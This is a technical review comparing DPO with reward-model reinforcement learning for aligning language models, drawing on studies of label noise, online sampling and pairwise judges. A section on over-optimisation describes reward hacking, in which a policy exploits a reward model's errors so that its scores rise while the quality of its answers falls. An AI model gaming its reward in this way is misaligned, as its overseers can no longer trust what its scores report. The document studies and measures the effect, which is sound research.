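Random mistakes in comparisons shrink the estimated gaps between scores, whereas errors in ratings average out if they are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but gives the opposite of the intended answer 10 per cent of the time. A summary whose score is 2 points higher then wins 80 per cent of comparisons instead of 88, and a model fitted to unlimited data estimates the gap as 1.42 points. A gap of 9 points shrinks to 2.2, because no summary can win more than 90 per cent of the time. A reward model and DPO both learn these smaller gaps because they fit the same formula, and collecting more comparisons does not correct them.

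Differences between raters harm ratings more than comparisons. If a lenient person gives one text a 4 and a harsh person gives a better text a 3, a reward model fitted to the raw scores learns the wrong order. A model trained with DPO also learns the wrong order if a developer turns those two ratings into a pair. Standardising each person's scores removes much of the problem, as it did for the students, but it requires enough ratings from each person to estimate how harsh they are.

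Plain comparisons do not record how strongly a judge prefers one text to the other, and this affects every method that learns from them, with or without a reward model. Better judges do not solve the problem, because even verdicts without errors show only the order, so judges have to be asked how strong their preference is. Developers can collect this information without committing to either method, since a reward model can use it as a weight on each pair and direct training can use it as a target, as CDPO does.

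## Language-model experiments on a fixed set of comparisons

If the models are flexible enough and training is exact, DPO and reward-based training lead to the same policy. Several teams have compared the two methods on real networks, giving both the same fixed set of labels.

### DPO against PPO

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that it performed about as well as PPO and was much simpler to run. DPO soon led many academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic were using reward models for ChatGPT and Claude. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) investigated whether better tuning of PPO would change the ranking.

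They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. A reward model that neither method had used in training gave average scores of 0.72 to PPO's answers, 0.61 to DPO's and 0.53 to the starting model's.

In competitive programming, PPO solved 22 per cent of the test problems and DPO solved none. The methods received different feedback, since PPO could run new programs against test cases, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

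Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used a stricter design. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on the same labels from five datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. The table shows the average score across 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
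| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by a small but statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It gained most in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but lost 2.5 points in truthfulness.

The choice of dataset affected scores much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's scores in the table span 6.3 points, and they ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO alone. The labels don't account for all of that spread, because the datasets also differ in size and prompts. But the quality of the texts seems to matter little. Training on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by the strongest models gave a score of 57.3, and the same number written by the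 weakest gave 57.5.

UltraFeedback's labels began as ratings, so the team could pick the winner of each pair in two ways. Using the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave a score of 61.0, and using a single overall rating gave 60.3. That difference is about as large as the one from switching from DPO to PPO.

### How both routes exploit errors

Over-optimisation is reward hacking against a learned reward model, in which the policy exploits the model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled comparisons with the gold model, trained a second reward model on those labels, and trained the policy on the second model's scores. They then scored the policy with the gold model to measure how much it had really improved.

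For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. By this formula, the whole gain has gone once the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

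DPO's implicit reward can be wrong in the same way as a reward model, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Suppose β is 0.1 and a reward model overrates a rare kind of summary by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning run to its optimum would make those summaries about e^(0.5/0.1), or 148, times too common relative to the rest. DPO's implicit reward is β ln[π/π_ref], so if it is 0.5 too high for those summaries, the policy already produces them about 148 times too often relative to the rest.

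Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in direct training as the policy moved away from its starting point. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. With a weak penalty, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, as its finite targets would suggest, and the problem was worst in the smallest model.

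The study shows that over-optimisation is hard to detect from the comparisons themselves. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred summary had no discernible relation to the win rate of the generated summaries. The study did not test reinforcement learning, so it does not show which method over-optimises sooner.

### Rising accuracy and falling quality

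In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's comparisons, once with DPO and once with a reward model and GRPO. They had GPT-5.2 compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. As DPO moved the policy further from the starting model, its implicit reward predicted held-out human verdicts increasingly well, but the win rate of its answers peaked and then declined. Under GRPO, the reward model's scores and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested.

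While the policy was close to its starting point, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at a similar KL divergence. He and colleagues attribute this to DPO learning directly from human judgments, whereas GRPO learns from a reward model trained to predict them. As the policy moves further from its starting point, DPO's fixed pairs resemble the policy's outputs less and less. GRPO showed no decline, but a longer run or a weaker penalty might have produced one.

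Neither route was consistently better in the full comparison. The table adds scores from a second judge, the Skywork reward model. It also adds results for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers. The computing times are for training on Anthropic's data and include training the reward model where there is one.

| Method | Win rate, GPT-5.2 (%) | Score, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | GPU-hours |
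|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 | 6.6 | 68.7 | 18.7 |
| IPO | 84.5 | 8.5 | 72.4 | – |
| PPO | 80.9 | 7.8 | 72.8 | 58.1 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 84.6 | 8.6 | 70.6 | – |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 8.2 | 73.3 | 30.6 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 | 10.4 | 77.9 | 27.9 |

Ultra-DPO, the team's method, combines the routes without a separate reward model or new labels. Each step applies the DPO loss to a stored pair, then samples fresh outputs, scores them with the policy's implicit reward, and makes the better-scoring ones slightly more probable. With half of the human labels, Ultra-DPO had a higher win rate than every other method with all of them.

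HyPO, described earlier, also adds fresh unlabelled samples to DPO, but uses them to pull the policy back towards its starting point. In Ultra-DPO's best settings, the samples push the policy further away, in the direction the comparisons have already set. That makes the result sensitive to the penalty on the fresh samples. When He and colleagues reduced the penalty almost to zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

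### Why a policy makes a poor reward model

DPO's implicit reward usually ranks new texts less accurately than an ordinary reward model, even when both start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference to how each computes its score.

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising one text's score also raises the other's. The implicit reward is instead a sum over tokens, and the token probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Making "excellent" more probable therefore takes probability away from alternatives such as "superb". As a result, raising the reward of a comparison's winner can lower the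 reward of a paraphrase of it.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers, assuming that training leaves the internal representations unchanged. However long training runs, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, while an ordinary reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are good enough.

The next experiment tested the idea with statements that a model had to agree or disagree with. Both the ordinary reward model and the implicit reward learned perfectly to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. On paraphrases of those answers, the ordinary reward model was right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, so it almost always preferred disagreement.

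The gap was smaller in realistic settings and sometimes reversed. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 67% | 60% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
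| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Same subject, different wording | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit reward did better when models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code, and the token argument does not explain why. The first two rows matter most for a developer whose prompts resemble the training data, and they favour a separate reward model. They also suggest one way the policy can be the weaker of the two models in Shi and colleagues' four cases.

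Another explanation for the gap is that a policy has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, although its policy never produced one. So a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing may still explain why DPO's outputs are sometimes worse, but that is a different question from how well its implicit reward ranks texts.

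### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Direct methods also differ in how they use each comparison. DPO and IPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. Pointwise methods use the same pairs but treat each text separately, pushing every winner's score up and every loser's down.

Suppose the winner's score is 3 and the loser's is 1. The DPO loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a gradient of magnitude 0.119 on each. A simple pointwise loss, −ln σ(winner's score) − ln σ(−loser's score), pushes the winner's score up with a gradient of only 0.047 and the loser's down with a gradient of 0.731. The pointwise loss therefore mostly pushes the loser's score toward negative values, even though the two are already in the right order.

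Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared four pairwise and four pointwise methods, tuning each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise methods won between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent. If the grouping made no difference, all four pairwise methods would outscore all four pointwise ones once in 70 times. The split was the same with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed. On an easier summarisation task, seven of the eight methods won more than 90 per cent of the time.

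Their explanation is that some prompts tend to score higher than others, and that pointwise losses use part of the network's capacity to change those overall levels. A small model on a hard task has no spare capacity for this, and a model on an easy task has plenty, so the difference appears between these extremes. Böhm and colleagues' reward models for summaries showed a similar pattern: training on pairs removed differences between articles that regression had to learn. Neither study tested direct training against a separate reward model, but both support keeping the two texts of a comparison together in the loss.

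### Bad labels and weak reward models

Random errors in the labels shrink the gaps that both reward-based training and DPO learn, so in theory neither has an advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, similarly prove that a method for correcting such errors leads to the same policy whether it is built into reward-based training or into DPO. They add an unknown error term to the score gap of each comparison and penalize each unit of error by λ, which limits how much weight a single comparison can have in updating the scores. Under the ordinary loss, a label to which the model assigns almost no probability has a weight close to 1. With λ at 0.6, no label can have a weight above 0.6.

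In practice, flawed data seems to harm DPO more than PPO. Xu and colleagues used a dataset in which the preferred response is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model gave safe answers 42 per cent of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5 per cent, and DPO to only 55. Three changes then improved DPO's results.

| Change, added to those above it | Safe answers, DPO | Helpfulness score |
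|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | −4.2 |
| First fine-tune on the dataset's safe responses | 72% | −1.6 |
| Drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 81% | 2.5 |
| Drop pairs in which both responses are safe | 96% | −2.9 |

The last change made the answers much less helpful, which is unsurprising because it removed the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. A pair of unsafe responses probably harms DPO more than it harms reinforcement learning with a reward model, because the DPO loss only makes one unsafe text more probable relative to the other. A reward model can learn from other pairs that a safe answer is better than both, and reinforcement learning can then find that answer by sampling.

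Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern with Chatbot Arena votes. The volunteers who voted seem to have preferred more toxic answers, and training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. However, neither team flipped a known share of the labels and then trained with both methods. Both datasets also have other problems, such as responses unlike the policy's own, so it is unclear how much label errors contributed to DPO's poorer results.

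Training from scalar rewards depends on the reward model, a weakness that DPO lacks. In Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, it did worse than online DPO when the reward model was weak. Ivison and colleagues found that improving an already reasonable reward model helped little. Adding datasets to the reward model's training raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained on it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics problems.

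The prompts also matter, because a reward model may not generalise to new ones. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, training on unlabelled prompts from the mathematics benchmark raised the share of problems solved from 46 to 62 per cent. DPO cannot use unlabelled prompts. But training a Llama 3 model on a broader mix with extra mathematics and coding prompts lowered its average from 65.8 to 58.9, below both DPO's 64.1 and the starting model's 61.3.

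### Tuning, compute and the choice of judge

Differences of a point or two between methods are smaller than the effect of tuning them badly. On programming problems, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO cut the share of introductory problems solved from 39 to 18 per cent. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44 per cent. The same changes made little difference in dialogue. Even the first version scored well above DPO there, so tuning does not explain PPO's lead on that task.

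Direct methods are just as sensitive to tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to the loss of one pointwise method and tuned it, which raised the method's win rate on summaries by 43 points. Teams also tend to tune their own methods more thoroughly than the ones they compare against. The search ranges for Ultra-DPO allow 100 combinations of settings, compared with 24 for DPO and 15 for GRPO, so part of Ultra-DPO's lead may come from the wider search.

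Choosing β by how accurately the policy ranks held-out pairs is common, but it can cause over-optimisation. When Najafi and Fyshe (2025) selected settings for direct methods this way in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, the result was always the smallest β they tried. A small β lets the policy move far from its starting point, where He and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the answers got worse. Choosing β by the quality of generated answers avoids this but requires someone to judge them.

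The two methods also need different amounts of compute. PPO used about three times as many GPU-hours as DPO in He and colleagues' experiment, and generating text took up more than 95 per cent of PPO's training time in Ivison and colleagues'. A developer with a fixed computing budget could therefore try several DPO settings for each PPO run. The reward model used with PPO can also be larger than the policy. Ivison and colleagues, for example, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy, though their five-dataset comparison avoids that confound.

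Most of these experiments rely on model judges, which tend to favour long answers. This could inflate DPO's scores, because DPO amplifies any preference for length in the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of small models followed length especially closely, and that penalising length did not stop over-optimisation. Length explains little of the difference between methods in the Ultra-DPO experiments, though, since adjusting for it changed no AlpacaEval win rate by more than 1.4 points.

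Judges can miss over-optimisation for other reasons. When Ivison and colleagues kept training a policy against its reward model, its AlpacaEval results continued to improve while its scores fell on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. The choice of judge can also change which route scores higher. On Anthropic's data, DPO scored almost three points higher than GRPO with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but GRPO scored higher with the Skywork reward model.

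## Language-model experiments with fresh samples and new feedback

In most comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning, only reinforcement learning trains on fresh outputs, so any lead for PPO or GRPO could come mostly from the fresh outputs rather than the reward. Several teams have tested this by running DPO or IPO on fresh pairs with the offline loss unchanged. Some labelled the new pairs with a frozen reward model fitted to the original comparisons, and others used new judgements.

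### One loss, old pairs and fresh ones

In an early test with a frozen model, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran IPO offline and online on four public datasets. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the human judges and relabelled every stored pair. The offline version trained the policy on those pairs. The online version first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label fresh pairs from the current policy, so both versions relied on exactly the same judgements.

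At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpful answers than for the other two datasets. Tuning probably doesn't explain the lead, because the team tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of texts. They saved every labelled pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs were hardly better than the original dataset on three of the four tasks. Light shuffling did no harm, though, and performance fell only with heavy shuffling. A policy can therefore learn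 from slightly out-of-date samples, so a developer can generate a large batch and train on it for a while.

Offline training did not benefit from better texts either. It barely improved on the starting policy when the finished online policy wrote both texts in every pair, even though these texts were much better than the stored ones. Pairs worked better if at least one text came from the starting policy. The results depended on how close the texts were to those the policy was already producing, which fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that pairs from strong and weak writers gave almost the same results.

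The offline policies learned the task they were trained on, and came to pick the winner of a stored pair 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The online policies stayed below 50 per cent, yet wrote better answers. Offline training often made both texts in a pair less probable, as in Song and colleagues' example. In online training, the policy is likely to write both texts, so lowering the loser's probability removes a mistake the policy was making.

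The choice of loss and the size of the policy also explained little of the gap. When the team replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy only to imitate the preferred response, the gap remained on two of three datasets, although training on the shuffled pairs then worked as well as training on the ordered ones. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

### New labels from a larger model

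*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used new judgements, but a model supplied them. At each step the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses to each prompt. A large version of PaLM 2 compared them in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position, and DPO updated the policy on the result. A second model was trained with offline DPO on existing human comparisons. People then judged both models' responses.

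| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful answers | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless answers | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Online versions of IPO and of SLiC, a third direct method, beat their offline versions by similar margins on the summaries. The margins are large, but the online and offline versions differed in the age of the texts, the number of labels and the judge, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

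In a four-way test on the summaries, people preferred online DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time, offline DPO's 7 per cent, and that of reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to human comparisons 6 per cent. The reinforcement learning method also used fresh outputs, but without fresh labels it did no better than offline DPO. This suggests that the gain came mainly from the new labels, or from the much larger model that gave them. That seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' result, in which a frozen preference model was enough.

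Online DPO used far more labels than people could practically provide. It overtook the offline version after about 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 comparisons. APRIL's readers took 43 seconds to compare two summaries, and at that rate people would need about 6,100 hours to make that many comparisons.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score fresh outputs and trained the policy to imitate them, with more weight on the better ones. The model's scores agreed with human judgements more often than its comparisons did, and the resulting policy outperformed both Guo and colleagues' method and online reinforcement learning from human feedback. So the usual argument for comparisons, that judges find them easier, may not apply to model judges.

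### Why fresh outputs should add nothing

The success of frozen reward models is harder to explain than that of new labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this success seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A reward model's information comes only from the comparisons and the language model it started as, and DPO has access to both. The policy's own samples contain no new human preferences.

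They also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy when β is 1 and the available reward models are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies. Fitting a reward model then selects the same policy as DPO, and reinforcement learning on that reward only recovers that policy.

The proof assumes that optimisation is exact and that the available policies include the one that would fit the comparisons best if any policy were allowed. It doesn't require the comparisons to cover all possible outputs.

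The results in practice were different. The team trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss with the same settings throughout. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a frozen reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The reward model started from the same network as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026 reports these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

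| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on stored pairs, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on fresh pairs from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on stored pairs, then on fresh pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A single batch of fresh pairs beat the stored pairs by about six points. Some of this gain may come from pairing the best of 25 summaries with the worst, since the stored pairs probably had less contrast. However, Tang and colleagues found that contrast alone did little.

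### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

At least one of the proof's assumptions must be false, and Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations. One is that offline training cannot hold the policy close to its starting point, as the coverage theorems suggest. They accept that this contributes, but in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, has not closed the gap. Another is that extra samples make the best policy easier to find, even if they add no new information. If so, more samples should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent and the larger model's from 60.8 to 61.2.

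Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To remove that variety, the team took all the stored pairs from the starting model and had GPT-4o label them. Offline DPO then reached 56.8 per cent, and a round of fresh pairs labelled by a frozen reward model still raised this to 65.2 per cent.

Reward models handled unfamiliar texts better than DPO's implicit reward did, which was the remaining candidate explanation, but they were also better on familiar texts. On held-out comparisons, the smaller reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 and DPO's implicit reward had 0.526. Removing the reference policy from DPO raised its likelihood to 0.567, so the reference policy accounts for part of the difference, but the rest remained unexplained.

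Their own proposal is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a finished text is a simpler function to learn than writing a good one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when large enough to learn complicated ones, so fitting a reward model tends to find a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies. On this account, sampling adds no information about people's preferences but turns an easily learned reward into a policy that would have been hard to learn directly.

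The difference in difficulty comes from writing one token at a time. With no reference policy and β at 1, the policy's score for the next token must equal

Q = ln(sum of e^(reward) over every text that could follow)

Suppose a text can start with token A or token B, and each can be continued in four ways. The four texts starting with A have rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and those starting with B all have a reward of 1. Each token's score is the log of the sum of its texts' exponentiated rewards, which is 3.14 for A and 2.39 for B. The best policy therefore starts with A 68 per cent of the time, although the texts starting with A have a lower average reward. A reward model only has to learn the eight rewards, while a policy, including one trained with DPO, also has to learn these sums.

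The team varied the size of the reward model between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and used it to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better. The team took this as evidence that judging summaries is relatively simple. But in Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, a policy learned to judge routes that it couldn't write, which suggests that the simplicity of judging is only part of the explanation.

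### Where the advantage disappeared

If the explanation is right, the advantage of fresh samples should disappear when judging text is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The researchers first shortened the texts to two words to leave a policy little planning to do. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a round of fresh pairs raised this only to 23.2 per cent. They then made judging harder by using ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a reference unavailable to the learner. To predict that score exactly, a reward model would have to encode the reference, and a model that encoded it could generate it directly. Offline DPO scored 0.354, DPO with fresh pairs 0.352, and a second pass over the stored pairs 0.358.

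Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so stored pairs cover them better, and the coverage theorems would also imply a smaller gap. A reward model that can't guess the hidden reference will label fresh pairs badly, which would make those pairs useless however hard judging is relative to writing. The hypothesis has passed more tests than its rivals, but it has not been established.

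It also predicts that the gap would close with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the policy directly. In an earlier version of the paper, training on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset produced a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. Even the full dataset was evidently far too small for the gap to start closing.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh sampling helps when the stored data don't contain the outputs that the reward model scores highest. When the stored data did contain those outputs, online training had no clear advantage. They also found that losses that lower the probability of bad outputs, as DPO's does, had a separate benefit that complemented that of fresh sampling.

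Fresh data can even be worse than static data. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2026) found that training DPO on the policy's own outputs was three times as effective as training on static data for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper proposes that training has two stages. A model first needs diverse examples, which its own outputs may not provide, and gains more from high-quality examples once it has absorbed the preferences. A developer with a weak starting model may therefore do better to begin with other models' texts.

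### The reward model and the fresh outputs, separated

Online DPO with a frozen reward model differs from offline DPO in using a separate reward model and fresh outputs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested these two differences separately. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 4,700 of Anthropic's dialogue prompts, and a larger reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. Their iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a different third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight answers per prompt, and a reward model fitted to the original comparisons picked the best and worst.

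They then ran the same three rounds with a policy's implicit reward in place of the separate reward model. They also built a method, DP3O, that uses a separate reward model but no fresh outputs. For each stored pair, DPO pushes the predicted chance that the recorded winner wins towards 1. DP3O pushes it towards

α + (1 − α) × the reward model's estimate of that chance

so with α at 0.5 and an estimate of 0.7, the target is 0.85. A narrow win then has less influence than a clear one, even though the dataset records both in the same way.

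The table shows the average of each method's win rates against the starting model's answers and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Source of the preference signal | Stored pairs | Fresh pairs, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels or implicit reward | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Separate reward model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

Fresh outputs alone added 3.5 points to DPO, a separate reward model alone added 4.7, and the two together added 9.4. By these figures, the reward model accounts for at least half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. This share is approximate because DP3O also replaces yes-or-no labels with probabilities. When the iterative version used probabilities too, it reached 74.3 per cent.

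Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests why the separate model helps. They assigned the winner of each training pair at random, so there was nothing to learn. DPO memorised the random labels almost perfectly and got worse at predicting real ones, while the reward model, which started from the same network, stayed at chance. A policy seems able to fit noise in a small dataset that a reward model does not fit. This result and Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis both support using scarce comparisons to train a reward model, even if the developer then trains the policy with a DPO-style loss.

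DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on bigger models trained on UltraFeedback. With Mistral 7B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 19.3 per cent for DP3O and 18.2 per cent for DPO. On Mistral, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the computing time.

### What another round adds

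Training for another round on fresh outputs labelled by a frozen reward model requires only computing time. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, one such round after offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate by 9.6 points, while a second pass over the stored pairs raised it by 2.5. For the larger model, the fresh round added 4.5 points, and training on fresh pairs from the start did slightly better than adding them afterwards.

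Iterative DPO can do worse than offline DPO if it is stopped too early. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it overtook offline DPO only in the third and last round. Its average win rate was 41.2 per cent after the first round, 61.8 after the second and 72.7 after the third. Each round also used new prompts, so the increases cannot be attributed to fresher outputs alone. The three rounds took 2.7 hours, including fitting the reward model, compared with 0.9 hours for offline DPO.

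The benefit of fresh samples depends on how accurately the reward model judges them. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate during online training because the policy's outputs grew less like the texts the preference model had learned from. New judgements of recent outputs can correct this, but more sampling alone cannot. A developer can check whether new judgements are needed by having people compare a few hundred fresh pairs and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline.

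Training can use fresh samples without a new expert judgement for every pair. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for research experiments and also acts as its own reward model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stands in for an expert whose judgements are scarce, and gives the reward model written criticism. The study measures progress against the number of expert judgements used, and treats training directly on the expert's scores as the upper limit. Written criticism can explain why a plan is weak, so each judgement may carry far more information than the single bit in a comparison.

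Extra rounds of training can make results worse when the labels are poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4 to 49.1 per cent, though DP3O beat both with 59.6. With 45 per cent flipped, an answer that should win 88 per cent of comparisons wins only 54 per cent, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from. Offline DPO then scored 37.6 per cent, while iterative DPO fell from 19.3 after one round to 12.8 after two and 11.3 after three. In each round, a reward model that was mostly wrong scored eight answers, and the next policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as if those scores were reliable.

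## Reinforcement learning rewarded by pairwise verdicts

GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group of outputs, so a judge could compare the outputs with one another instead of scoring each one. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a model judge makes these comparisons, and its verdicts determine the reward for reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Nash-MD also rewards a policy for winning comparisons, but it is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats. The newer systems are mainly meant to make the reward more accurate on tasks such as long reports, stories and role-play, where no program can check the answer.

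### From verdicts to advantages

In the most thorough design, each training step on a prompt works as follows.

1. The policy samples a group of G outputs.
2. The judge compares every pair, often in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which text comes first.
3. Each output's reward is the number of other outputs it beats, divided by G − 1.
4. GRPO normalises these rewards within the group to get the advantages.

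Suppose a group has four summaries and the judge's verdicts put them in the order A, B, C, D. A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C one and D none. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

These numbers would be the same whether A was slightly better than B or far better. In the earlier example with three summaries, win rates partly reflected the size of the quality differences, but only because the judge sometimes picked the worse text. A model judge that always gives the same answer to the same question provides no such information, so if its verdicts are consistent with one another, the win rates within a group show only the order of the texts.

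### The case against separate scores

Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (*ArenaRL*, 2026) trained language-model agents, which use tools over many steps, to plan trips and write research reports. They found that a judge's scores bunch together as the policy improves, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When the judge scored the same outputs repeatedly, the random variation was about as large as the differences between outputs. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the noise along with the real differences.

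Suppose the outputs' true quality and the judge's random error both have a standard deviation of 0.03. The better of two outputs then gets the higher score only 75 per cent of the time. Comparing the two directly helps if it produces less noise than scoring them separately and subtracting. But a developer could also reduce the noise by averaging several scores for each output. With nine scores each, the better output would come out ahead 90 per cent of the time. Comparing all pairs in a group of eight uses seven verdicts on each output, so some of its advantage may come from the extra judging.

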